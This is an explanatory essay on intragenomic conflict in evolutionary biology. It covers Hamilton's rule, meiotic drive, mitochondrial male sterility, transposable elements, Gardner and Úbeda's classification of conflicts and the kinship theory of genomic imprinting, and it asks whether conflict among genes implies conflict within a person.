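# Do the genes within one organism share interests, and does conflict among them predict conflict within a person?

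## What does it mean to say that a gene has interests?

Intragenomic conflict occurs when natural selection favours different effects on the same trait from different genes in one individual. It can arise because an individual's genes are not all passed on by the same routes. The evolutionary biologists W. D. Hamilton, Robert Trivers and David Haig, who helped build the theory, suggested that this conflict might also appear in the mind as hard choices, inconsistency or a divided self. Judging their suggestion requires some genetics and care with the word "interest", which has a technical meaning when biologists apply it to genes.

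### Two copies and a fair lottery

A gene is a stretch of DNA that has a function, often to specify a protein. Genes lie along chromosomes, the long DNA molecules in the nucleus of a cell, and a gene's position on its chromosome is its locus. The DNA at a locus can differ between people, and geneticists call the variants alleles. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one member of each pair from the mother and one from the father. At most loci, a person therefore has one copy of the gene from each parent, and the two copies may or may not be the same allele. Genes on the X and Y chromosomes do not always come in such pairs, and mitochondria, small energy-producing bodies in the cell, have a little DNA of their own that usually comes from the mother alone. Most genes lie on the other 22 pairs, the autosomes, and the simplest reasoning about shared interests applies to these genes.

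An egg or a sperm carries only one of the parent's two copies of each autosomal gene. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each copy has an equal chance of being the one included. Much depends on how well this law holds in people.

Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, tested whether a man's sperm split evenly between his two alleles wherever those alleles differ. They used data from 41,189 sperm from 25 men. The sequencing covered only about a hundredth of each sperm's genome, so they worked out each man's two sets of chromosomes from the patterns across all his sperm and used those to fill in the gaps. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no locus departed significantly from 50:50. The most uneven locus, near the end of chromosome 2, had one allele in about 56 per cent of one man's sperm. Across the whole data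 set, two sperm from the same man carried the same allele at an average of 49.9996 per cent of the sites where they could have differed.

The team estimated that the test would detect a 58:42 bias about nine times in ten in a sample of average size, but it could miss a much weaker one. They had to leave out highly repetitive DNA, which in some other species includes sequences that bias their own transmission. The test also used only sperm, so its results don't show whether bias occurs in eggs.

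A possible exception has since turned up in family records. Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, used a child's sex as a marker of whether the father had passed on his X or his Y chromosome. Close to half (50.2 per cent) of the 76,445 people in a Utah genealogical database were male. But one male line, followed over seven generations, had produced 60 sons in 89 births, as one would expect if its Y chromosome carried a gene that raised its own chance of being passed on. This evidence is only suggestive, because the family stood out in a search through 26,865 male lines, the p-value after correction for that search was 0.025, and nobody has yet examined the men's sperm. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues write that no such gene has been definitively identified in humans, so for ordinary purposes we can treat the lottery as fair.

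### What the word "interest" abbreviates

Natural selection makes an allele more common when its effects get it copied more, on average, than rival alleles at the same locus. Organisms die, and sex breaks up their combinations of genes, but a gene can pass through thousands of generations as a series of copies. In the 1960s and 1970s, George Williams and Richard Dawkins built on this contrast to develop the gene's-eye view of evolution, in which biologists ask which genes gain copies because of a given trait.

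A gene's "interest" here means the outcome that would leave the most copies of the gene in later generations. Suppose two alleles differ only in that one makes its carrier slightly more likely to feed a hungry sister. Saying that feeding the sister is in this allele's interest means that the allele would spread at the other's expense. It doesn't imply that genes have wishes or awareness, and anyone who dislikes the word can replace it with the longer statement about alleles.

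Some biologists and philosophers strongly dislike talk of genes having interests. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten 2022) reviews their objections. The population geneticist Brian Charlesworth, reviewing a book on genetic conflict by Trivers and Austin Burt, praised it but objected that genes do not "want" anything, since evolution is a mechanical process of changing gene frequencies. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called thinking in terms of agents a trap, because it helps with some problems but misleads on foundational ones, and because people who start talking of little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. His warning applies directly to the suggestion that conflict among genes predicts conflict within a person, because it is easy to slip from talking about genes that disagree to talking about selves that disagree.

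The reply is that talking about genes' interests produces predictions that can turn out to be false. Ågren and Patten describe how Laurence Hurst and Hamilton used this approach to ask why so many species have two sexes. When two sex cells fuse, each may bring its own mitochondria, and the two sets could compete and harm the cell. Hurst and Hamilton proposed that separate sexes evolved to prevent this, with one sex contributing no mitochondria. They supported the idea with a mathematical model in which a gene that destroys its own cell's mitochondria can spread if it is associated with a preference for the opposite mating type. They also predicted that separate sexes would occur in organisms whose sex cells fuse but not in those that only exchange nuclei, and they found that pattern.

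Intuition about what a gene would "do" can also be wrong. In an explicit genetic model by Manus Patten, alleles on the X chromosome that helped males spread more easily than those that helped females, even though an X spends two thirds of its time in females and so might be expected to evolve to suit them at the expense of males. The result depended on an assumption about how strongly a male's single X acts compared with a female's two, and without that assumption the bias towards females could return. This is why Ågren and Patten want the licence in "licensed anthropomorphizing" to come from a formal model. The researcher imagines being in the gene's place to form a hypothesis, then checks it mathematically.

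Even if we allow talk of interests, it means less for genes than for animals. Jonathan Birch, in his review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, points out that an animal with flexible behaviour faces something like a choice, whereas a particular piece of DNA has no options to choose among. A gene's "choice" is a way of describing how one allele displaces others in a population over many generations. That seems right, and it means that a conflict of interest between genes is so far a fact about which alleles would spread under which conditions, and doesn't yet involve conflict within a person.

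### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatives also carry copies of a gene, so an allele can benefit from its effects on someone other than its carrier. Trivers, in *Genetic conflict within the individual*, defines relatedness, *r*, as the chance that a gene will be found in another individual by direct descent from a common ancestor. Descent matters because, although two strangers have identical DNA at most loci, a gene that made people help strangers at random would help carriers of its rivals as readily as carriers of itself. Only kin carry the same allele more often than expected by chance.

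Hamilton's rule, from papers he published in the 1960s, gives the condition under which selection favours costly help:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in units of reproduction, such as surviving offspring.

A woman and her full brother can inherit the same copy of a gene through either parent. For any gene she carries, the probability that she got it from their mother is ½, and if she did, the probability that their mother passed the same copy to her brother is also ½, so the maternal route contributes ¼. The paternal route contributes another ¼, so *r* between full siblings is ½. A half-brother with the same mother and an unrelated father can share the copy only through the maternal route, so *r* is ¼.

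Suppose that by helping, she has one fewer child and her brother has three more. For a full brother, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. For a half-brother, *rb* is ¼ × 3 = 0.75, so selection works against it. In general, selection favours helping a full sibling who gains more than two children for each one the helper forgoes, or a half-sibling who gains more than four.

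The rule can be written as *rb* − *c* > 0. The brother's gain, *b*, is multiplied by *r*, the helper's own loss, *c*, is subtracted in full, and selection favours helping if the result is positive. Adding up an action's effects on the reproduction of everyone it affects, each weighted by relatedness to the actor, gives the action's inclusive fitness. Helpers do suffer such losses in long-tailed tits, small birds in which some adults help to raise chicks that are not their own. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) found, in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, that helping reduces the helpers' survival.

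Researchers disagree about how much the rule explains. Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up, so that two helpers achieve exactly twice what one does. Later theorists kept the rule exact in non-additive cases by redefining *b* and *c* as statistical quantities (partial regression coefficients). In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) compared this statistical cost with the cost that a hypothetical experiment would measure, and the two did not match in their simple model. The general version can therefore be true without showing what caused what. The sibling calculations need only the additive version, which is usually enough to show where the interests of genes diverge.

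### Why the genes in a body mostly agree

In his sums, Hamilton treats the woman as if all her genes stood to gain or lose together. Trivers describes this as the prevailing assumption in most of biology in the 1980s. On that view, selection always improved the individual's reproductive success, or more exactly its inclusive fitness. Genes either helped the organism and spread, harmed it and dwindled, or were neutral and drifted. The view did not allow for a gene that harmed its carrier and spread anyway. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett calls this assumption the phenotype view, a name he takes from Trivers. The phenotype is the organism's body and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Spurrett compares the genes to equal shareholders in the individual's reproductive success.

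Fair transmission makes the shares equal because every autosomal gene copy in a person has an even chance of entering each child. A habit that gives the person two more children therefore gives every copy one more expected descendant, and a habit that gives four more children gives every copy two. Ranking any set of options by expected descendants produces the same order for every copy, so selection among those options does not set one copy against another. This shared ranking lets biologists treat a whole organism as if it pursued a single goal, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose.

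Autosomal genes also share the same interests in helping relatives, provided they act the same way whichever parent they came from. Haig calls such genes "uninformed". The ¼ for a half-sibling is an average over genes from both parents, and it applies to all of them. Selection therefore favours each of these genes helping a half-sibling only when the half-sibling gains more than four times what the helper loses.

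Spurrett accepts the phenotype view as largely correct, either as a claim about most genes or as an approximation for the whole organism. The exceptions are genes that fail one of the two conditions. Some stretches of DNA, called selfish genetic elements, spread by promoting their own transmission even when this harms the organism. And how active some genes are depends on which parent they came from, because of a chemical marking in eggs and sperm known as genomic imprinting.

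### From genes to persons

Such exceptions support the claim that genes in one body can have different interests. Discussions often conflate that claim with two others: that the difference affects bodies and brains, and that it leaves the person in conflict. Trivers moves within a few sentences from imprinted genes and unequal relatedness to "a paternal self and a maternal self" that are often at odds.

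To show that genes' interests differ, we need the rules of inheritance, some facts about who mates with whom, and arithmetic like that above. The result would be the same even if the difference had never affected what any gene does.

Spurrett reads the theory as a conditional prediction. When genes' interests differ, selection should favour genes that act on the difference, provided they gain by it and a mechanism for doing so can evolve. But the gain may be tiny, or the mechanism may do too much harm. For instance, silencing one parent's copy of a gene leaves the body without a backup if the other copy is defective. We can only find out whether a given difference in interests has affected growth, brain tissue or behaviour by measuring animals and people.

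Conflict within a person is different from conflict among genes. A person might be called conflicted if their choices fit no stable ranking of the options, or if their mind has lasting parts with goals of their own. Showing either would take psychological evidence as well as genetic evidence. A buyer and a seller who want different prices for a house can settle on one price. Similarly, genes with opposed effects on appetite could produce a definite appetite in a person who never feels torn about what to eat.

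## How can genes in the same body come to have different interests?

Two genes in one body have different interests if one is more likely than the other to pass to a child, or if they differ in their relatedness to the carrier's kin. *Genes in Conflict* (Burt and Trivers, 2006) collects the evidence for both, covering every kind of organism except bacteria and viruses. Much of the book is a catalogue of selfish genetic elements, which range from a fragment of a gene to a whole set of chromosomes. Burt and Trivers add that such elements are a minority and that most genes cooperate within individuals (quoted in Ruiz's 2006 review of the book).

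### Unequal relatedness and biased transmission

Trivers uses the sex chromosomes to illustrate unequal relatedness. A man passes his Y chromosome to every son and to no daughter, so a gene on the Y that made him favour his sons would spread even if it harmed his daughters. His X goes to every daughter and to no son, so selection on X-linked genes would favour the opposite bias. Each of his autosomal genes has a one-in-two chance of reaching any child, son or daughter, so selection on them would favour resisting both biases.

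The logic is sound, but Trivers knew of no good case in which a male animal's X or Y chromosome biases how he treats his offspring. He suggested that autosomal genes may determine this behavior because they far outnumber the genes on the X and Y.

The evidence for biased transmission, which Trivers calls drive, is much stronger. In drive, a gene is inherited by more of the offspring than Mendel's law predicts.

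### A mouse chromosome that disables rival sperm

Some mice carry an unusual form of chromosome 17 called the t haplotype. A male with one t haplotype and one ordinary chromosome 17 passes the t haplotype to about 90 per cent of his offspring, at least when the female mates only with him. The t haplotype does this by producing a poison and its antidote. Sperm that carry the ordinary chromosome lack the antidote, so they may swim in spirals or prematurely release the chemicals they need to enter an egg.

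In females, the t haplotype has the usual 50 per cent chance of reaching an offspring. If half of its carriers are male, its average chance is 70 per cent, or 1.4 times the usual figure. A rare t haplotype could therefore spread even if it reduced its carriers' number of offspring by a quarter, since 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05, which is above 1.

Mice with two t haplotypes are harmed most, since they either die or, if male, are sterile. Few mice inherit two while the t haplotype is rare, but more do as it spreads, and their deaths and sterility make it harder for the t haplotype to replace the ordinary chromosome completely.

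Drive also changes which other genes can spread. Trivers imagines a gene that raises male survival by 10 per cent and lowers female survival by 15 per cent. On an ordinary chromosome, selection would remove it. But male carriers pass the t haplotype to 90 per cent of their offspring and female carriers to 50 per cent. Within the haplotype, the gain in males therefore counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the loss in females for 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so the gene spreads. Females with the t haplotype should therefore do worse than males with it. These females are less fertile, less symmetrical and less dominant than other females, while males with the haplotype perform about as well as other males.

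The t haplotype has grown over roughly three million years to about 1 per cent of the mouse genome. It contains four inversions, or flipped stretches of chromosome, which keep the driving genes and the antidote together. Segregation Distorter, a similar system in fruit flies, shows why the parts need to stay together. *Selfish genetic elements*, a review in *PLOS Genetics*, explains that an altered gene kills sperm whose chromosome carries a sensitive version of a repeated sequence called Responder. A chromosome with both the altered gene and the sensitive sequence would destroy the sperm that carry it, and researchers don't see that combination.

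Drive can also occur in females. Trivers reports that one driving element in monkeyflowers is passed to 58 per cent of the offspring through the female side. Plants with two copies lose about 20 per cent of their male fertility, which roughly cancels the advantage.

The most extreme rate comes from the fungus *Neurospora*, which produces its spores in rows of eight. A review of Burt and Trivers's book in *American Scientist* (2006) describes crosses between two strains in which four of the eight spores always died. One strain has a group of linked genes that kills every spore without them, so 100 per cent of the survivors carry these genes. Four spores would have carried the genes anyway, so the killing produces no extra copies. The genes can still become more common because the spores without them die, but the fungus loses half its spores.

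Schenkel, Patten and Ågren show in *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* that an organism's way of life can weaken or remove the limit that such harm places on the spread of selfish elements. For instance, if the death of some offspring leaves more food for the rest, the parent may lose little, and the killer gene carried by the survivors benefits.

### Mitochondria that stop a plant making pollen

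Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, so a single plant produces both seeds and pollen. Its mitochondrial genes typically reach the next generation only through its seeds.

Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial gene gets into all 100 of the plant's own seeds and none of the others. One copy of an autosomal gene gets into half of each group, also 100 in total. Now suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the resources it saves to produce ten more seeds. The mitochondrial gene now reaches 110 seeds, but the autosomal copy reaches only 55. The autosomal copy would reach 100 again only if the plant doubled its original output to 200 seeds.

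Botanists call this loss of pollen "cytoplasmic male sterility". In many species that have it, genes in the nucleus have evolved that restore the pollen. Crosses between species often expose the conflict, because a hybrid can inherit one species' male-sterility gene without the matching restorer. The mitochondrial gene gains by changing how the whole plant divides its effort between male and female reproduction, which is closer to a conflict over behaviour than the way the t haplotype disables sperm in mice.

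In animals, mitochondria are usually inherited from the mother, so a mitochondrial mutation that benefits females can spread even if it harms males. Biologists call this Mother's Curse. Screens of fruit flies have found mitochondrial mutations that harm males and have no effect on females. In humans, one of the *filles du roi*, women who emigrated from France to Quebec in the seventeenth century, carried a mitochondrial mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mainly affects men. Many of her descendants inherited the mutation. This case shows only that harm to men did not cause selection against the mutation, not that the harm helped it spread.

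### DNA that copies itself to new places

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Each copy has the usual 50% chance of entering a given egg or sperm, but an element with more copies is more likely to get at least one of them in.

Trivers describes how one of these elements, Ac, moves while the cell is copying its chromosomes. After the cell copies Ac, one of the two copies jumps ahead to a stretch the cell hasn't reached yet, and the cell copies it again, making three copies instead of two. Another type, called a LINE, stays in place but makes an RNA version of itself and a protein that nicks the DNA somewhere else. An enzyme then turns the RNA back into DNA at the nick.

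Trivers puts the usual rate at perhaps one such event per thousand rounds of egg or sperm production, which gives the element a tiny advantage compared with that of the t haplotype. At that rate, a harmless element would take about 700 generations to double in number. An element would not spread if each copy reduced the carrier's offspring by much more than 0.1 per cent.

The elements can harm the organisms that carry them. In male fruit flies, each additional insertion of an element called P on the X chromosome reduces survival on average. According to a review of the book in the *London Review of Books*, new insertions in humans cause a small percentage of new cases of genetic disease, including haemophilia.

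About half of the human genome consists of transposable elements or their remains. Most of these sequences lost the ability to move long ago, so it doesn't follow that half of our DNA is now in conflict with the rest. Some insertions have proved useful, and *Selfish genetic elements* links them to many adaptive changes in fruit flies and dogs.

### How common is conflict of this kind?

Selfish elements are "a universal feature of life", according to a library catalogue's description of Burt and Trivers's book. Transposable elements best support this claim, because biologists have found them in every species examined, according to the *London Review of Books*. The book also describes elements that exploit almost every stage of sexual reproduction. In about half of scale insect species, for example, males discard all the genes they inherited from their fathers, so their sperm contain only their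 mothers' genes.

Sex between unrelated individuals is another reason to expect conflict, because it keeps bringing selfish elements together with chromosomes that lack them. Trivers describes a yeast experiment that tested this with a homing gene, whose enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, so it ends up with two copies of the homing gene. Researchers introduced the gene into laboratory populations at a frequency of 20 per cent. Over five sexual generations, its frequency tripled in outbred populations and stayed the same in inbred ones. With inbreeding, the gene is more often paired with another copy of itself and has nothing to convert. Inbred lines that carry a harmful element also compete with lines that are free of it.

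A survey of 353 British plant species found a similar pattern, with B chromosomes much more common in outbreeding species. B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that a plant doesn't need, and they often spread by drive. The pattern may not hold for every selfish element, because self-fertilisation also reduces a population's effective size, which weakens selection and can allow harmful DNA to build up.

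Some conflict between genes may be hard to see. Once a genetic element has spread to every member of a species, or other genes have suppressed it, its carriers may look normal. Hybrids can reveal such elements, as they do in plants with male sterility. But hidden conflict makes it harder to test the claim that conflict is common, because an organism with no visible conflict might contain suppressed conflict or none.

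The reviewers were more cautious. The *London Review of Books* reviewer guessed that, apart from transposable elements, most kinds of selfish element occur in only a few species and are rare even there. The *American Scientist* reviewer wrote that some species seem to have no selfish DNA, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about transposable elements. Burt and Trivers say that they "describe logic beyond what the evidence will verify". Presgraves (2026) notes that biologists have long debated how much selfish elements matter. Conflict seems possible in nearly all sexual species, but it is much less clear how much it affects a typical animal.

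### A general definition

Burt and Trivers's catalogue gave no general definition of intragenomic conflict. The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Francisco Úbeda proposed one in 2017, based on inclusive fitness.

A gene here means a particular physical piece of DNA in a particular body. It came from either the mother or the father, and which parent it came from can affect its relatedness to the carrier's kin. An allele has no single parent of origin because it has copies in many bodies, some from mothers and some from fathers.

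Suppose that one gene, gene 1, had full control of a trait. Changing the trait would change the gene's inclusive fitness by

Δ*H*₁ = Σⱼ Δ*α*₁ⱼ *r*₁ⱼ

Here *j* stands for each individual the change affects, including the carrier. Δ*α*₁ⱼ is the effect on that individual's reproduction, and *r*₁ⱼ is gene 1's relatedness to that individual. The formula multiplies the two for each individual and adds the products. With one helper and one relative, the sum is the *rb* − *c* of Hamilton's rule, and selection again favours the change if the sum is positive.

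The same calculation for another gene in the same body gives Δ*H*₂. The two genes conflict over the change if one sum is positive and the other negative, because selection then favours opposite effects on the trait. If both sums are positive, selection at both genes favours the change, even if one sum is larger.

### One male, two genes, three kinds of conflict

The sums can differ because the two genes differ in their relatedness to someone, or because the change has different expected effects on reproduction for each gene. Gardner and Úbeda separate relatedness to the carrier's descendants from relatedness to other kin, which gives them three kinds of conflict. They illustrate each by comparing a gene on a male's X chromosome with a gene on one of his autosomes.

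Origin conflict arises when genes in the same body came from different ancestors and so differ in their relatedness to kin other than descendants. For example, suppose a male's mother has each of her offspring with a different partner. His X chromosome certainly came from her, and each of her other offspring has a ½ chance of inheriting the same copy, so his X-linked genes have a relatedness of ½ to them. His autosomal genes have a relatedness of ¼, as is usual for half-siblings.

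Suppose he can help a half-sibling have three more offspring by having one fewer himself. For the autosomal gene, the sum is −1 + 3 × ¼ = −0.25, and for the X-linked gene it is −1 + 3 × ½ = +0.5. Selection on the autosomal gene therefore works against helping, while selection on the X-linked gene favours it. The two genes conflict in this way whenever the number of offspring he gives up, divided by the number the half-sibling gains, is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range selection on both genes favours helping, and above it selection on both works against helping. If the mother had kept to one partner, both genes' relatedness to the siblings would be ½ and there would be no conflict, so whether these genes conflict depends on who mates with whom.

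Destination conflict arises when genes differ in their relatedness to the carrier's descendants. A father passes his X chromosome to all his daughters, so an X-linked gene's relatedness to them is 1, while an autosomal gene's is ½. If caring for daughters lowers his own reproduction by 3 units and raises theirs by 4, the net effect, weighted by relatedness, is +1 for the X-linked gene and −1 for the autosomal one. Trivers could find no good example in nature of a similar case, so the calculation shows only that the genes' interests differ.

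The mouse t haplotype is another example of unequal relatedness. In a father with one copy, the haplotype's relatedness to his offspring is about 0.9, while the ordinary chromosome's is about 0.1. Gardner and Úbeda also include transposable elements in this category, because these elements leave more copies in the offspring's genomes. They treat biased transmission, which Trivers listed as a separate source of conflict, as a form of unequal relatedness.

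Situation conflict arises when genes tend to occur in different kinds of carrier, so that the same trait has different average effects on their success. Gardner and Úbeda imagine an ornament that attracts mates for males but attracts predators to either sex. Autosomal genes are in males half the time, but X-linked genes are in males only a third of the time, because females have two X chromosomes and males have one. If predation lowers the success of any carrier by 2 and extra mating raises a male's by 5, the ornament's average effect is 5 × ½ − 2 = +0.5 for an autosomal gene and 5 × ⅓ − 2 = −0.33 for an X-linked one. Selection therefore favours autosomal genes that promote the ornament and X-linked genes that suppress it, even when both are in a male.

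| Kind of conflict | Example | Autosomal gene gains if cost ÷ benefit is below | X-linked gene gains if cost ÷ benefit is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Helping maternal half-siblings | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Destination | Caring for daughters | 0.5 | 1 |
| Situation | Growing an ornament that helps only males | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The ornament example is the least robust of the three. It assumes that a gene has the same effect in either sex, and a gene that acted only in males would avoid the problem. It also assumes that one copy of an X-linked gene affects a female as strongly as it does a male. If one copy has twice the effect in a male, who has no second X, males and females count equally in the average. The threshold for the X-linked gene then rises to 0.5 and the conflict disappears. Manus Patten's model of the X chromosome depended on a similar assumption.

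Gardner and Úbeda also count greenbeard genes under situation conflict. A greenbeard gene gives its carrier a visible marker and makes the carrier favour others with it. Carriers are more likely than average to meet others with the marker, so a rule about how to treat them can affect the spread of the greenbeard gene differently from the spread of genes elsewhere in the genome.

### Why they rejected earlier definitions

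Some earlier definitions of genetic conflict were based on how genes are passed to the next generation. In 1981, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby divided the genome into sets of genes inherited in different ways and defined conflict as occurring between those sets. Werren (2011), in *Selfish genetic elements, genetic conflict, and evolutionary innovation*, describes conflict between elements that enhance their own transmission and the rest of the genome. Gardner and Úbeda found these definitions too narrow. A maternally derived gene and a paternally derived gene on the same pair of autosomes are equally likely to be passed to a child, but they can conflict over how to treat a half-sibling.

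Alan Grafen's treatment had the opposite gap, leaving out driving chromosomes because he assumed fair transmission throughout. In 2006, Okasha tied intragenomic conflict to selection among the genes within one organism. That covers drive, but it leaves out a gene that can spread by making its carriers less generous to half-siblings, since such a gene needs no advantage over other genes inside the body.

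Laurence Hurst and colleagues gave the most widely used definition in 1996, but it was too broad. They said that genes conflict if the spread of one creates the conditions for another, active in the same individual, to spread with the opposite effect. Suppose that an animal's best body length is 10 centimetres and the average is 9. A mutation that produces a length of 10.3 centimetres might spread because it brings the animal closer to the best length, and a second mutation that takes off 0.3 centimetres might then spread too. The definition would count this ordinary fine-tuning as conflict because the two mutations have opposite effects, even though 10 centimetres is best for both.

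Gardner and Úbeda's definition also excludes conflict between mates, even when a gene in one harms the other, because the genes are in different bodies.

### Later uses and limits of the theory

The review *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity* has since adopted the three categories. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) instead divided selfish elements into those that distort transmission and those that distort the organism's traits. The mouse t haplotype distorts transmission, while an X-linked gene that made a male more generous to his maternal half-siblings would distort a trait.

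Patten and colleagues' division is probably the more useful one for studying conflict within a person. An element that disables sperm may harm its carrier without directly affecting what the carrier wants or does. Many of the best-documented selfish elements act on sperm, spores or the copying of DNA, so their number is weak evidence for conflict over behaviour.

Gardner and Úbeda acknowledge another limit of their method. It compares what would happen if each gene alone controlled a trait, but real genes share control. Predicting the trait that actually develops would require a further model of how genes share that control. Their calculations for the male also don't show that any X-linked gene has evolved to act on the difference.

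They conclude that ordinary autosomal genes, which make up most of the genome, have little scope for conflict with one another, but that X-linked genes may be involved in all three kinds of conflict. Autosomal genes whose activity depends on which parent they came from are an exception. These genes fall under origin conflict, and Trivers considers them the most important case for humans.

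## Why would genes from the mother and genes from the father disagree?

The most widely accepted explanation of parent-specific gene expression is the kinship theory of genomic imprinting, which Haig first worked out for plants. As a doctoral student in Sydney, he applied Trivers's theory of parent-offspring conflict to seeds. He recalls in *Genomic Imprinting*, an online Edge talk, that because of this work he had a theory of imprinting "ready to go" when he heard that imprinting existed.

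### From seeds to pregnancy

*Parent-Specific Gene Expression and the Triploid Endosperm* (Haig and Westoby, 1989) discusses endosperm, a tissue in the seeds of flowering plants that takes food from the mother plant and passes it to the embryo. Its cells usually contain two copies of the mother's genetic contribution and one of the father's. The earlier idea that extra sets of chromosomes make a tissue more vigorous doesn't explain why the extra set comes from the mother.

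Newer explanations started from competition among seeds, in which more food for one tends to mean less for the others. The mother is equally related to all her offspring, so her inclusive fitness is greatest when she feeds them equally. Each seed is more closely related to itself than to its siblings, so selection on its genes favours taking more than an equal share.

When a seed takes food from its siblings, its paternally derived genes may lose less than its maternally derived ones. All the seeds on a plant have the same mother, so a maternally derived gene in one seed has a one-in-two chance of being in any other. But the seeds may have different fathers, and a paternally derived gene is then less likely to be in the others. Haig and Westoby, in *Genomic imprinting in endosperm*, gave two conditions for imprinting to evolve in this way. Mothers must sometimes have offspring by more than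 one father, and genes active in the offspring must help to get resources from the mother. Mammals can meet both conditions, and Moore and Haig (1991) extended the theory to them in *Genomic imprinting in mammalian development*.

Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, used a simple model of pregnancy that puts numbers on the disagreement. A mother divides a fixed amount of food between a fetus and one later offspring, and each extra unit of food benefits an offspring less than the one before. If a gene in the fetus has relatedness *r* to the later offspring, the share of food for the fetus that would best serve that gene is

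1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

For a maternally derived gene, *r* is ½ and the best share for the fetus to take is two thirds. For a paternally derived gene, *r* depends on who fathers the later offspring. If the fetus's father has none of them, *r* is 0 and the best share is everything. If he fathers half of them, *r* is ¼ and the best share is four fifths. If he fathers all of them, *r* is ½ for both sets of genes, and the conflict disappears.

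How quickly the benefit of extra food falls off affects the exact shares but not the direction of the disagreement. Even the fetus's maternally derived genes do best with more than the half share that would suit the mother. A common name for the theory, "parental conflict", is therefore misleading. *Coadaptation and conflict misconception and muddle* points out that conflict between genes of maternal and paternal origin is different from conflict between mothers and fathers. Both sets of genes are in the fetus, and the father may no longer be present.

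Selection also depends on average relatedness over many generations, so one couple's fidelity doesn't remove the conflict. *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* (2011) notes that lasting partnerships are common in most human populations but that a significant proportion have always broken up. A fetus whose parents stay together for life can therefore still have genes that evolved to take more from the mother because some mothers changed partners.

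Crosses between two species of deer mouse partly test this theory. *Peromyscus maniculatus* females mate with several males, while *Peromyscus polionotus* is monogamous. According to Discover's *Social life & genomic imprinting*, females of the monogamous species have enormous young when they mate with males of the other species, and the reverse cross produces small young. The theory predicts this if, in the species with multiple mating, genes from the father have evolved to promote growth more strongly and genes from the mother to limit it more strongly. Both crosses combine one set of autosomes from each species, so the difference in size must depend on which species was the mother and which was the father. Imprinting would produce such a difference, but the mothers' wombs and mitochondria also differ between the crosses.

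### Bob, Maddy and Paddy

The same reasoning applies after birth. Spurrett uses Haig's example of Bob, who has two half-siblings. Maddy shares his mother, and Paddy shares his father. Suppose Bob can give Maddy a benefit *B* at a cost *C* to himself.

Bob and Maddy are half-siblings who share a mother. Each of Bob's maternally derived genes has a one-in-two chance of being in Maddy, so selection on these genes favours helping her when the benefit to her (*B*) is more than twice the cost to him (*C*). His paternally derived genes are absent from Maddy, so selection on them does not favour helping her at any cost to him, however large the benefit. If a gene's effects do not depend on which parent it came from, selection favours helping her when *B* > 4*C*.

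| Gene in Bob | Selection favours helping Maddy if | Selection favours helping Paddy if |
|---|---|---|
| Maternally derived | *B* > 2*C* | never |
| Paternally derived | never | *B* > 2*C* |
| Uninformed about its origin | *B* > 4*C* | *B* > 4*C* |

This conflict continues however much Maddy gains, because her gains do nothing to spread the paternally derived genes. In the earlier example, the conflict between X-linked and autosomal genes ended when the benefit was large enough.

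The conflict disappears if Bob's help benefits Maddy and Paddy equally, because both sets of his genes then benefit equally. It is greatest if he can take something from Paddy and give it to Maddy without losing anything himself. His maternally derived genes then gain exactly what his paternally derived genes lose, and a gene whose effect doesn't depend on which parent it came from neither gains nor loses on average.

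These differences also matter only if Bob treats the two half-siblings differently. *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* argues that people have inborn responses to kinds of relatives but must learn from their surroundings who those relatives are. For example, a child might respond differently to a new baby if an unfamiliar man had replaced the mother's previous partner. If children respond to all new babies in the same way, the relevant relatedness is an average over babies with the same father and babies with a different one. According to the chapter, it is also unclear whether humans have evolved a special response to paternal half-siblings, who often live elsewhere. The arithmetic for Paddy may therefore have affected human evolution less than the arithmetic for Maddy.

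Without inbreeding, Bob's maternally and paternally derived genes are equally related to his children and grandchildren, so no such conflict arises in his dealings with them. With his father, the usual pattern reverses, so selection on maternally derived genes favours taking more and selection on paternally derived genes favours restraint. Among more distant kin, relatedness can differ even if nobody changes partner. For example, if women leave home to have children and men stay, neighbours may be more closely related through their fathers. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* predicts that paternally derived genes would then favour more bravery and belligerence than maternally derived genes. This prediction comes from a model, so it can guide the search for a conflict but doesn't show that one has affected anyone's behaviour.

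### How a gene can act on its origin

A gene's DNA sequence can't record which parent it came from, because the same sequence passes through both men and women over the generations. Chemical marks on the DNA record this instead. Cells in the ovary and testis mark certain stretches differently, mainly by attaching small chemical groups called methyl groups. Many of these stretches, known as imprinting control regions, each control a cluster of nearby genes on the same chromosome.

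The marks survive fertilisation and persist in the body's cells, where they affect whether nearby genes are active. The effect can be limited to certain tissues or stages of life. When the individual produces eggs or sperm, new marks that match the individual's own sex replace the old ones. Haig gives the example of a gene that he inherited from his mother. It acts as a paternal gene in his daughter, and if she passes it on, it will act as a maternal gene in her children.

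An allele inherited from a father in one generation can be inherited from a mother in another, so selection can favour an allele with a conditional effect, such as being active when inherited from a father and silent when inherited from a mother. Haig (1997), in *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting*, calls a gene's effects parentally antagonistic if they increase its inclusive fitness when it comes from one parent and reduce it when it comes from the other. An allele that produces such an effect only when the effect increases its inclusive fitness can replace one that always produces it.

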